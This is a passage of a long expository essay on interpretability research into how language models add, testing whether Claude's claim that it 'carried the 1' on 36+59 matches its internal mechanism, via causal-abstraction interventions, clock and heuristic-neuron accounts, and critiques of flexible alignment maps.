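The two methods in dispute can be written as causal models. As before, the first number has tens digit a₁ and ones digit a₀, and the second has b₁ and b₀. Both models compute the ones sum, s = a₀+b₀, and use its last digit, d, as the last digit of the answer.

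In the carry model, s has a further effect:

- The carry c is 1 if s is at least 10, and otherwise 0.
- The answer is 10(a₁+b₁+c) + d.

In the parallel model, s determines only d:

- The estimate e is the approximate size of the whole sum, less than 5 away from the true value. It comes from the two numbers by a route that doesn't go through s.
- The answer is the number ending in d that is closest to e.

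Without intervention, both models get every two-digit sum right, but their answers can differ if someone changes only s. In the carry model, 10c+d always equals s, so the answer is 10(a₁+b₁)+s. For 36+59 that is 80+s, and any change in s changes the answer by the same amount. In the parallel model, only the last digit of s affects the answer, which stays close to the original estimate.

Suppose the base is 36+59 and the source is 30+54, whose ones sum is 4. When s is set to 4, the carry model has a last digit of 4 and no carry, so it gives 84. The parallel model still has an estimate near 95 but now has a last digit of 4, so it gives 94, the closest number ending in 4.

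With 37+57 as the source, the ones sum is 14. The carry model has a last digit of 4 and a carry of 1, and gives 94. The parallel model again gives 94, because it treats 4 and 14 alike, so this swap doesn't distinguish the two models. A swap can distinguish them only if exactly one of the two ones sums, the source's or the base's, produces a carry.

| Base | Source | Ones sum inserted | Carry model | Parallel model |
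|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59 | 37+57 | 14 | 94 | 94 |
| 36+59 | 30+54 | 4 | 84 | 94 |
| 30+54 | 36+59 | 15 | 95 | 85 |

These predictions follow from the definitions of the two models and were not measured on any network. The estimate doesn't have to be very precise. In the second row, any estimate between 89 and 99 gives 94.

The test does not show the order of the steps. A carry-select adder, which computes both possible tens digits and then uses the carry to select one, would also give 84 in the second row. An output of 84 would support the broad claim that Claude carries, but not the claim that it added the ones first.

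An output of 94 would be evidence against carrying only if the swap had changed every place where the network represents the ones sum. If the size pathway had its own copy of that information, the experimenter could change the last digit without disrupting the carry. To test the parallel model, the experimenter could instead insert the estimate from 30+54, about 84, into 36+59 and leave the last digit at 5. If that model is right, the output should be 85. If Claude failed both tests, neither model would be a good description of how it adds.

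### The published interventions on Claude

Ameisen and colleagues intervened on the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly by suppressing them rather than swapping in values from another sum. They took a group of features, such as those for a number ending in 6, and set each feature's activity to the negative of its original value while keeping attention fixed as it was in the normal run. This pushes the network away from "ends in 6" without choosing a digit to replace it, so the carry model doesn't predict a definite result.

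Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36+59 made Claude confidently answer 98, and suppressing the features for the 9 made it answer 91. In both cases the last digit changed and the tens digit stayed at 9. The carry model can produce both answers, so this doesn't show that the tens digit is independent of the ones. In that model the answer is 80+s, where s is the sum of the ones digits, so 98 corresponds to s = 18 and 91 to s = 11. Both values are above 10, so the carry would still be 1.

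Ameisen and colleagues point out that 98 has the same last digit as 9+9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 6+6=12 and an answer of 92, not 91, and they warn against reading much into such patterns. The answers don't automatically fit the parallel model either. The answer 98 is the closest number ending in 8 only if the estimate is above 93, and 91 is the closest ending in 1 only if the estimate is below 96. An estimate of 94 or 95 would meet both conditions. Such an estimate is compatible with the rough label "near 92", but could not have been predicted from the label alone.

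Another experiment by the same team comes closer to an interchange intervention. In the citation from the journal *Polymer*, where Claude in effect adds 36 to 1959, they replaced the lookup feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The parallel model predicts this, because 1998 is the closest year to 1995 that ends in 8. So does the carry model, because 1950+30+18 is also 1998. The swap can't distinguish the two models because both sums, 15 and 18, produce a carry. Substituting a feature for "0 plus 4" would have distinguished them, because the carry model predicts 1984 and the parallel model predicts 1994.

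The effects inside the network are better evidence than its answers. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the last-digit features of either number, this also suppressed the rest of the last-digit pathway, including the lookup for 6 plus 9 and the feature for "the sum ends in 5". The size pathway stayed mostly intact, including the features for a sum near 92. In the carry model, the ones sum helps to determine the tens, so disrupting the ones sum should normally disrupt the tens too.

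Someone defending the carry model could reply that the disrupted signal still amounted to a ones sum above 10, as the answers 98 and 91 suggest, which would explain why the tens digit did not change. This is possible, but only if the carry still happens when the features that look most like a ones sum are strongly suppressed.

The defence also has trouble explaining why Claude's answers spread over a range of only about 5 when the researchers suppressed the lookup features for 6 plus 9 directly. If the carry model lost its ones sum, it would have only the tens digits, which narrow the answer to between 80 and 98. So Claude seems to have had more precise information about the size of the sum than the tens digits give, and that information didn't come through the lookup. The parallel model predicts this, though it leaves open how the size pathway takes the ones digits into account.

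The reverse experiment is less useful for this question because both models predict its result. Suppressing the features for each number's rough size disrupted the size pathway and left the last-digit pathway alone. In the carry model, too, the last digit doesn't depend on the tens.

### Swapping the carry in other language models

The published interventions on Claude don't include a swap across the carry boundary, but Mueller and colleagues tried such swaps on two other language models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They swapped the carry alone, as in the example with 17+25, and used only sums that the model got right. They searched every layer at a few token positions and reported the layer with the best result.

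DAS reached an IIA of 35% in Gemma-2 and 65% in Llama. Selecting from features that didn't depend on the carry hypothesis, instead of learning new directions for it, raised the best result for Gemma-2 to 44%. Llama is more comparable to Claude because both write a two-digit answer as a single token, while Gemma-2 writes one digit at a time. But Mueller and colleagues think even Llama's partial success probably reflects the tens digit rather than a carry. That success also disappeared when the sources were chosen randomly.

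DAS did much better on multiple-choice science questions, where Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that stores the position of the right answer in the list. It reached 88% in Gemma-2 and 84% in Llama. So the low scores for the carry are not simply due to DAS being unable to find variables in these models.

Dalton ran a stricter version of the test on Olmo-3-7B, using pairs of longer sums with opposite carries into a chosen column. Dalton picked pairs in which changing the carry should change only one digit of the answer. A swap counted as a success only if the whole answer matched the prediction. With DAS, swaps succeeded on one of 64 new pairs (1.6%) at an early stage of post-training and on eight (12.5%) in the finished model. Dalton also replaced all the activity in one layer at the eight tokens just before the model worked out the chosen column, but this never produced the predicted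 answer on 64 other pairs.

Simple classifiers could still read the carry from Olmo's activity, as Dalton had found. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for calling an internal state a representation, which help explain how both results can be true. The state must contain information about the thing it represents, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be capable of being wrong. A successful classifier shows that the first condition is met. Swaps test the second, and they mostly failed in Olmo.

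Dalton considers several possible explanations for these failures. The network might spread the carry over many places or store it in a form that DAS can't pick out. The swaps might have been in the wrong location, or the search might not have found the best directions. The carry might also be the wrong variable to look for, and only this explanation would count against the carry model. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the experiments also took place in the middle of written working, where a model can read its earlier steps, so they are only indirectly relevant to an answer like Claude's 95.

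In earlier work on arithmetic in language models, several teams found internal components that they could use to change individual digits of an answer. But according to Dalton's survey, none had found a component that changes a digit and correctly updates the resulting carry without affecting the rest of the calculation, and most had not considered sums with carries.

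## Do networks ever add by carrying?

Some networks do add by carrying. The clearest examples are small transformers trained only on arithmetic, where swapping the internal carry changes the answer as it would in the school method. Language models trained on ordinary text seem to add differently, although some show signs of a carry too.

### Small networks that carry

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. The networks read the whole problem at once and gave the digits of the answer at three equals signs that followed it. Six copies, trained from different random starting points, all reached perfect accuracy.

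Kruthoff divides the carry algorithm into four steps and matches each one to a part of the network:

1. Attention in the first layer adds the two digits in each column.
2. The first layer also separates column sums of 10 or more from smaller ones.
3. Attention in the second layer passes this information to the next column on the left, which determines where a carried 1 belongs.
4. The last MLP adds the 1.

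The evidence comes mainly from *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network to see what goes wrong. When Kruthoff disabled the last MLP, digits that didn't need a carried 1 were still right at least 89% of the time, but digits that did need one were right at most 14% of the time. Almost all the errors on those digits were exactly 1 too low. A network damaged this way would usually answer 85 to 36+59 instead of 95, as if it had not carried the 1.

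Disabling one particular attention head in the second layer, one of several units there that move information between positions, made the network add a 1 to roughly half of the tens and hundreds digits that didn't need it. The network still added a 1 wherever one belonged. So this head helps to determine where the carries go, and the last MLP adds the 1s.

Claude's account of 36+59 would be true of these networks except for the order, because they add 3 and 5 at the same time as 6 and 9. Kruthoff found the same arrangement in small networks that predict one token at a time, as Claude does, and "suggestive evidence" of it in three language models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

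Addition is harder for a network that writes its answer from left to right. To write the first digit of 555+448=1003, it has to account for a carry that starts in the ones column and passes through two columns whose digits sum to 9. An earlier one-layer network could pass a carry only to the next column, so it answered 555+446 with 901 instead of 1001.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers to add, subtract or do both, mostly with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They made long chains of carries much more common in the training data than they would be by chance. Twenty-nine of the networks made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

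Quirke and colleagues examined the inner workings of the accurate networks and derived an algorithm that carries from left to right. Like a carry-lookahead adder, it sorts columns into those that generate a carry (state 1), those that would only propagate one (U, for uncertain) and those that do neither (0). It starts with the state of the leftmost relevant column and, as long as that state is U, replaces it with the state of the next column to the right. In 555+448, the hundreds and tens columns are both U, but the ones column is 1 because 5+8=13. All three columns therefore carry, and the answer begins with 1.

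In all 27 accurate networks that could add, an automated search found parts for every step of this algorithm. In one network for five-digit sums, which had 152 parts, the researchers kept the 48 on their map and set the rest to their average activity. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random parts instead.

Quirke and colleagues also swapped carries in four of the networks. Changing only the relevant carry changed exactly the digit it should have, while control swaps that kept the carry the same left that digit unchanged. Researchers mostly failed to get this result in Gemma, Llama and Olmo.

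Different networks use different heads for each step, so "it carries" is a true higher-level description of many different circuits. Describing any of them as adding the ones first would be false. Several heads often supply the same carry, so disabling any one of them has little effect. Similar backups in a language model could keep this test from revealing a carry.

Whether a network learns to carry seems to depend on its training. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned multiplication with a blank space before each digit of the answer and represented the incoming carry in that space. The paper suggests that large language models may lack such a representation because their data "never forced a systematic carry". Quirke and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply to large models, and they cite Claude 3.5 Haiku as an example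 of a model that adds in a different, hybrid way.

### Rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the arithmetic mechanism in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. They used only numbers that each model reads and writes as single tokens, so the model had to produce its answer in one forward pass.

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5% of the layer, are enough for most of the model's accuracy. Each of these neurons tends to respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226−68=158, for example, one neuron is active when the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the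 result leaves a certain remainder after division. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effect gives 158 the highest score.

Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important neurons to types of this kind. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. This is good evidence that the rules contribute to the answers, and that they overlap enough for a model to work without some of them.

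The researchers also checked whether Pythia had used a different method earlier in its training. From the first checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer cut its accuracy to nearly zero. So the rules of thumb don't seem to have replaced an earlier carry algorithm.

Nikankin and colleagues warn that single-token numbers may have influenced their results. The school method works on separate digits, so a model that receives 226 as one token has to extract them first. A model that reads one digit at a time might add differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 95 as a single token, so it is closer to the models in this study than to the small networks that carry.

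### Clocks

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose a more unified mechanism for addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, a model represents a number as a position on several circles at once and a position along a line. A circle with period T repeats every T numbers, so 6, 16 and 36 are at the same place on the circle with period 10. They identify periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The model's activity for a number a is a weighted combination of a itself and, for each period T, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). A circle stretched along a line makes a helix, and they call the whole arrangement a generalized helix.

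To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle, as if turning the hand of a clock. They call this the *Clock algorithm*. For 36+59 it would go as follows:

- On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn and 180°. Half a turn stands for 5, the last digit of the answer.
- On the circle with period 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. Together they make 342°, which stands for 95.

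The full turn on the first circle corresponds to the ten that a person would carry, but the algorithm drops it. The circle with period 100 works without it because it adds the whole numbers, not just their tens digits. So Claude's account would be false of a model that used the Clock algorithm, for the same reason it is false of a residue adder.

The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit of the answer, because numbers that are 10 apart have the same position on all three. The rest has to come from the larger circle or the line. In this respect, the Clock algorithm resembles Claude's method, which combines an exact last digit with an approximate size.

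To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with one number changed, then replaced its activity for that number with activity from the original sum. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Substituting only the values their helix formula predicts raised the score by up to 7.21, so the formula captures most of what matters for addition. The formula did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

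### Months and sums in Llama

A language model also has to add when someone asks which month comes six months after August. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle of twelve, even though it represents the months in a circle.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model represents the total, then swapped activity between month questions and ordinary sums. Inserting activity from 6+8 into a month question should produce the answer "February". Swaps like this worked about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly. In the same test with weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%.

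In the other direction, putting activity from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum should change the answer to 14. More than 60% of these swaps gave the expected total or, oddly, that total plus 100. None produced the name of a month. The totals 3 and 15 also remained distinct, although both stand for March. Even when Llama gave the wrong month, the swaps often produced the right total, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". In those cases, the error must have come from converting the total to a month.

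If Llama's explanation for its answer were that August is month 8 and 8+6=14, these experiments would support it. A human-sounding account of a model's arithmetic can evidently be right about an intermediate step. But this explanation would not show how the model gets from 8 and 6 to 14.

Feucht and colleagues traced that step to 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the others reduced it only to 86%, and most of the new errors involved two large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle.

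The small circles may be there for precision. Goodfire points out in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary for general readers, that neighbouring numbers are very close together on a large circle. A circle with period 2 separates 17 from both 16 and 18. When Feucht and colleagues disabled just the two neurons for odd and even, Llama's answers shifted towards the neighbours of the right answer.

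The circles are probably not the whole mechanism. The researchers could change Llama's answers by moving its activity to a different place on the circles, but only when they made the signal ten times its natural size. They conclude that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason.

A later experiment suggests the same. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained Llama to place the month and the number of months more exactly on their circles, without training it on the answers. Its accuracy on a harder set of month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy was 37.3%. So most of the improvement depended on changes the training had made outside the circles.

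### Two mechanisms or one?

Researchers partly present the bag of heuristics and the Clock algorithm as competing explanations. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe Nikankin and colleagues as claiming that models use heuristics "rather than a definite algorithm", and they offer the Clock as a definite one. Responding to earlier work on circular features, Nikankin and colleagues call such features "only a partial view" because many other features and heuristics are involved. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement.

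Much of it disappears on closer inspection. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a rule of thumb, but it is also a periodic feature with period 10, because it responds once every ten numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which applies the same classification, lists the remainder of the result among the typical patterns, along with the range of an input and the value of the result. A rule about remainders describes part of a circle, and a rule about ranges gives a number's approximate position on the line or on a large circle.

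The neurons that Feucht and colleagues studied fit both descriptions. One neuron combines a signal for whether the starting hour is a multiple of 5 with a signal for whether the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. By itself, this neuron looks like an entry in a lookup table, which fits Nikankin and colleagues' account of individual neurons. Together with the other neurons of the same period, it indicates the right place on the circle with period 5, as the Clock algorithm describes.

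Researchers still disagree about whether the rules amount to a single procedure that works the same way for every pair of numbers. If they do, mistakes should come mainly from imprecision, whereas a loose collection of rules could also leave some cases uncovered. Nikankin and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and found that problems it got wrong had, on average, slightly more relevant neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave weaker support to the right answer. This fits imprecision better than gaps in the rules. But they also found rules that failed to apply in some cases where they should have, and a model that gets a fifth of its sums wrong matches any exact algorithm only approximately.

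For Claude's account, it makes little difference which description is better. Neither includes a carry.

### Signs of a carry in language models

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained simple classifiers to read the carries in three-digit sums from the internal activity of Llama 3 8B Instruct. By layer 19, they were almost always right about the carry from every column. Yan doesn't claim that the model therefore follows the human procedure. The total also becomes readable at around layer 19, and a model that reached it without carrying would still contain this information, because the carries can be worked out from the total and the numbers being added. In 36+59=95, for example, the answer ends in 5, which is less than 6, so the ones digits must have added up to at least 10.

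An experiment in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models carry. The study identified separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. It then replaced the activity of the ones group with activity from another sum whose ones digits should produce a carry. If the group passed on its carry, an answer such as 572 should become 582. The results suggest that the groups work largely independently and that the carry comes from some other mechanism.

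This fits the parallel-pathway mechanism, but it also fits a model in which the carry has its own circuit, separate from the ones digit.

### Mistakes in long sums

A model's mistakes can also be evidence of how it adds, and models make many of them on long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers with between 1 and 100 digits, using 100 pairs for each length. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

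The first kind is *misalignment*, in which the answer begins as if one number had been shifted sideways before the addition. For 555555+123456, shifting 555555 one place to the left gives 5679006. The second is a *close carry error*, in which the model carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10, counting any carry from the right. Most of Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly made misalignment errors.

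The prompt ended with "Write just the answer", so the models were not supposed to show any steps. But some of them can reason in hidden text before they reply, and the paper doesn't report whether they did. Even without hidden reasoning, a long answer takes many forward passes, so these mistakes are only indirect evidence about how a model produces a short answer like 95.

Misalignment mostly concerns how a model represents numbers. Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o tended to shift a number by three places, and both appear to read long numbers in groups of three digits. GPT-5, which also reads digits in threes, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Gemini and Gemma read single digits and tended to shift a number by one place. A model could make these mistakes whether it carried or estimated.

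Carry errors that leave a digit off by 1 are more informative. A model that writes from left to right has to choose each digit before it writes the ones that follow. Three possible causes would produce these errors in different places.

| Cause | Columns that cause errors | Effect on the digit to their left |
|---|---|---|
| A carry drops out at random | Any total from 10 to 19 | 1 too low |
| The carry signal doesn't travel far enough | Columns whose own two digits add up to 9 | 1 too low or 1 too high |
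| The estimate of the remaining digits is too rough | Totals of 9 or 10 | 1 too high at 9, 1 too low at 10 |

Two sums show the difference between the first cause and the third. If a model drops carries at random, it should answer 28 to 19+19 as often as it answers 20 to 11+19. If it estimates the total, it should make the second error much more often, because 30 is at the boundary between the twenties and the thirties and 38 is far from it.

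Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors were much more common than other carrying errors. This is evidence against carries dropping out at random, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two causes. They mention other work that attributes such errors to models' inability to anticipate a chain of carries, the second cause. That would be the same failure as in the one-layer network that answered 901 to 555+446. But a rough estimate explains the pattern at least as well, even though the name "close carry error" suggests a faulty carry algorithm.

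One could separate the two by looking at columns whose digits add to exactly 10 with no incoming carry. Such columns always produce a carry, so they shouldn't be difficult for a model that used carry signals, but they should be for one that relied on a rough estimate. Bie and colleagues' categories don't distinguish these columns from those that reach 10 only because of an incoming carry.

When the last digit is correct, the parallel-pathway mechanism's errors on two-digit sums should be 10 too high or too low, however close the ones digits come to a total of 10. So carry errors in long sums where the digits total close to 10 don't suggest that the models used the mechanism Lindsey and colleagues described for 36+59.

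The errors also seem largely independent of each other. If a model fails at each close carry with probability p and makes no other mistakes, it should get a sum with n close carries right with probability (1−p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, for example, it would get about 74% of sums with 15 close carries right. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with 15 close carries by counting how many of the carries each model got right before its first error. The formula fitted Gemma 3 27B particularly well and most of the other models roughly. Several did better than predicted at the last close carry.

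### Sums longer than the training examples

The carry algorithm works for numbers of any length, so we might expect a network that has learned it to handle longer sums than it has seen. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested this by training Llama 3.2 1B further on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. The model got 94.44% of new sums in that range right. With 16 or 17 digits it got 0.10% right, and with 18 or 19 it got none. They argue that we should expect this collapse from a model that has learned patterns specific to its training examples instead of a general rule.

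This is weaker evidence against carrying than it looks, because a network can have a working carry and still be unable to line up digits in positions where it has never seen them. Kruthoff's networks have a carry circuit, but they could add six-digit numbers only after some training on longer sums.

Barman and colleagues' own results suggest that lining up digits is a large part of the problem. They gave another small model, Qwen3 0.6B, information about which column each digit belonged to, but nothing about carrying. On numbers three or four digits longer than any in its training, its accuracy rose from 0% to 34.20%. They acknowledge that longer sums test both whether a model can represent a longer number and whether it can apply the procedure to it.

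In another experiment, the prompt described column addition as a rule to apply repeatedly, and models had to write out every step, including the carry, before giving the total. For five-digit numbers, Qwen3 32B got 90 of 100 totals right, but wrote all the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90 cases. In the other 66, its written steps contained at least one error, so it can't have got the right total just by following them.

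## Could the carrying account be made true by choosing the right mapping?

Under causal abstraction, whether "I carried the 1" is true depends on an alignment map, which specifies what in the network stands for the carry. So one more defence of Claude's account of 36+59 is that researchers may have failed to find a carry in large language models because they haven't tried the right map.

But some maps would make the account true however the network added. Suppose we define "the carry" as the tens digit of the answer minus the two tens digits in the question. For 36+59=95, that is 9−3−5=1, so Claude carried a 1. To "set the carry to 0", we subtract 10 from the answer. By this definition, everything that adds correctly also carries, even the residue adder, which stores only remainders. If we allow any map at all, we learn nothing about Claude from finding that the account is true at some level.

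### A rock that adds

Philosophers of mind faced this problem decades ago, as Geiger and colleagues recount. Early theories held that a physical system performs a computation if we can match its states to the computation's states so that both go through the same sequence. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that such matches are too easy to find. For example, as a rock warms in the sun, we could let its temperature at noon stand for "add 6 and 9", its temperature a minute later for "carry the 1", and its temperature a minute after that for "answer 95". The rock goes through the right states in the right order, so according to these theories it has added 36 and 59. Philosophers call such objections *triviality arguments* because they imply that saying something computes is trivial.

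The match covers only what the rock happened to do. It doesn't specify what the rock would have done if the problem had been 32+43, or if someone had cooled the rock just before the carry. It also treats the whole rock as a single state, so no particular part of the rock stands for the carry.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s with a stricter theory. In his account, a computation's state has several components, and a physical system performing it must divide into parts whose causal relations mirror the relations among those components. A rock has no part that both registers whether a sum has a carry and helps determine the tens digit. On this theory, the rock doesn't add, and the residue adder adds but doesn't carry. Geiger and colleagues present causal abstraction as a more exact version of Chalmers's idea.

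The theory works well for systems with obvious parts, such as the wires of a circuit. In trained neural networks, though, researchers let the alignment map change the coordinates before they look for parts. What counts as a part then depends on the map, and a sufficiently flexible map can produce parts that the network doesn't have.

### Any network and any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is a real problem. If alignment maps can be as complex as we like, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any neural network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

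- One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of text.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activity.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
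- The network gets the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for the networks that people actually study, though they acknowledge that some can fail.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. For example, suppose a network adds without carrying. Its activity still contains all the information in the question, so a powerful enough map can compute from it that 6+9 is at least 10. The map puts this result in one coordinate, which we label "the carry", and keeps everything else in the remaining coordinates.

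Now we swap in the carry from 30+54, which is 0. The coordinates then describe the question 36+59 with a carry of 0. This combination never occurs when the network runs normally, so we can design the map to turn it into a pattern of activity that makes the network answer 85. The swap then has exactly the effect it would have in the carry algorithm. We can arrange the same for every other pair of sums, but only because we have built the carrying into the map.

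The theorem shows only that such a map exists. To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues used a second neural network, whose calculations can be run backwards, as the alignment map. They first tested it on small networks that judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With linear maps, the algorithm that starts by comparing the objects within each pair fitted the early layers much better than the third. With the more flexible neural network maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The flexible maps even reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

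In a further experiment, the researchers trained networks to use a chosen method for deciding whether "(A and B) or (B and C)" is true. A network can compute this as written or as "B and (A or C)", which always gives the same answer but has different intermediate steps. In the second layer of a network trained to use the first method, linear maps gave a nearly perfect IIA for that method and about 75% for the other. With flexible maps, the difference almost disappeared. In a network trained to use the second method, the first method's IIA was about 65% with linear maps but perfect with flexible ones. So a flexible map can make a network appear to use a method it was not trained to use, with an IIA as high as for the method it was trained to use.

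Sutter and colleagues found similar results in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the right name. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the answer is Juana. The algorithm under test had a single internal variable for the order of the names. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task.

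However, when the researchers tested the largest model on names they had not used to train the map, the alignment failed for the random version of the model but stayed perfect for the trained version. The map for the random version had probably memorised particular names.

### Many explanations of one network

The problem can also arise with simple maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list and test possible explanations exhaustively. In their maps, certain ranges of a neuron's activity stood for 1 and others for 0.

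They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR is also the last digit of the sum of two binary digits, since 0+1=1 and 1+1=10. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The check for "both" computes the carry in binary addition. Another way is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse, which doesn't involve the carry. So even for XOR, one can ask whether a network that always gives the right answer works out a carry along the way.

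Méloux and colleagues first looked for smaller circuits inside the network that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85, and could interpret each one as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then started from algorithms instead. They tested only two and found 159 mappings with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm, so the network implemented both by the usual causal test.

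As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many different tasks.

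These totals count one algorithm found in two places as two explanations. That doesn't matter for Claude's account, because "I carried the 1" doesn't specify where the carrying happened. Multiple explanations are a problem for the account only if an algorithm with a carry and one without it both fit.

In language models, much of the variety may be harmless. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the models may still copy both in the same way. Connections that the search found for only one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of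 the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare and common tokens also didn't disrupt the copying.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In these models, the tests did show that the two circuits worked differently.

If researchers found ten different addition circuits in Claude, they shouldn't conclude that it had ten ways of adding. But this doesn't help to decide between the carry model and the parallel model, which predict different answers when someone changes the ones sum.

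### Parasite features

Restricting the maps to simple ones, meaning rotations or other linear maps, doesn't solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, shows this with the carry as one of its two main examples. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the usual method, uses only rotations, which turn the coordinates without stretching them.

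The study begins with a thought experiment about a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. An added neuron registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, but it has no connections to anything later in the network, so the neuron can't affect the model's choice of verb.

We can next swap activity along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. If the base sentence is about a man and the source sentence is about a woman, the swap changes the unconnected neuron, which has no effect on the output. But it also shifts activity along the verb direction, so the model may write "are". The model would then seem to choose between "is" and "are" by gender.

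Sutter and colleagues call a direction *discriminative* if activity along it separates the inputs into two groups. They call it a *steering direction* if pushing activity along it changes the output in a predictable way. Networks contain many of each. An alignment map has found a *parasite feature* if it uses a discriminative direction to push activity along a steering direction when the network itself doesn't connect the two.

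The mathematics is fairly simple. Let h be the activity on the base input and h′ the activity on the source. Swapping one coordinate of a linear map replaces h with

h + (r·h′ − r·h)w

Here r is the direction along which the swap measures the difference between the two inputs, and w is the direction in which it pushes the base. These must be the same in a rotation but can differ in other linear maps, so we can choose r to be a discriminative direction d and w to be d + λs, where s is a steering direction at right angles to d and λ sets the strength of the push along s.

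Suppose, with invented numbers, that activity along d is +1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one, and that a push of −5 along s lowers the answer by 10. If the base is 36+59 and the source is 30+54, the difference along d is −2. With λ set to 2.5, the swap pushes the activity by −5 along s, and the answer drops from 95 to 85. The carry algorithm predicts the same answer, but the result would be the same however the network worked out the 9 in 95.

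The push has to be strong enough to change the output when the two inputs belong to different groups, and weak enough to leave it alone when they belong to the same group. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable λ exists if

(m + t)/(2δ) < g/v

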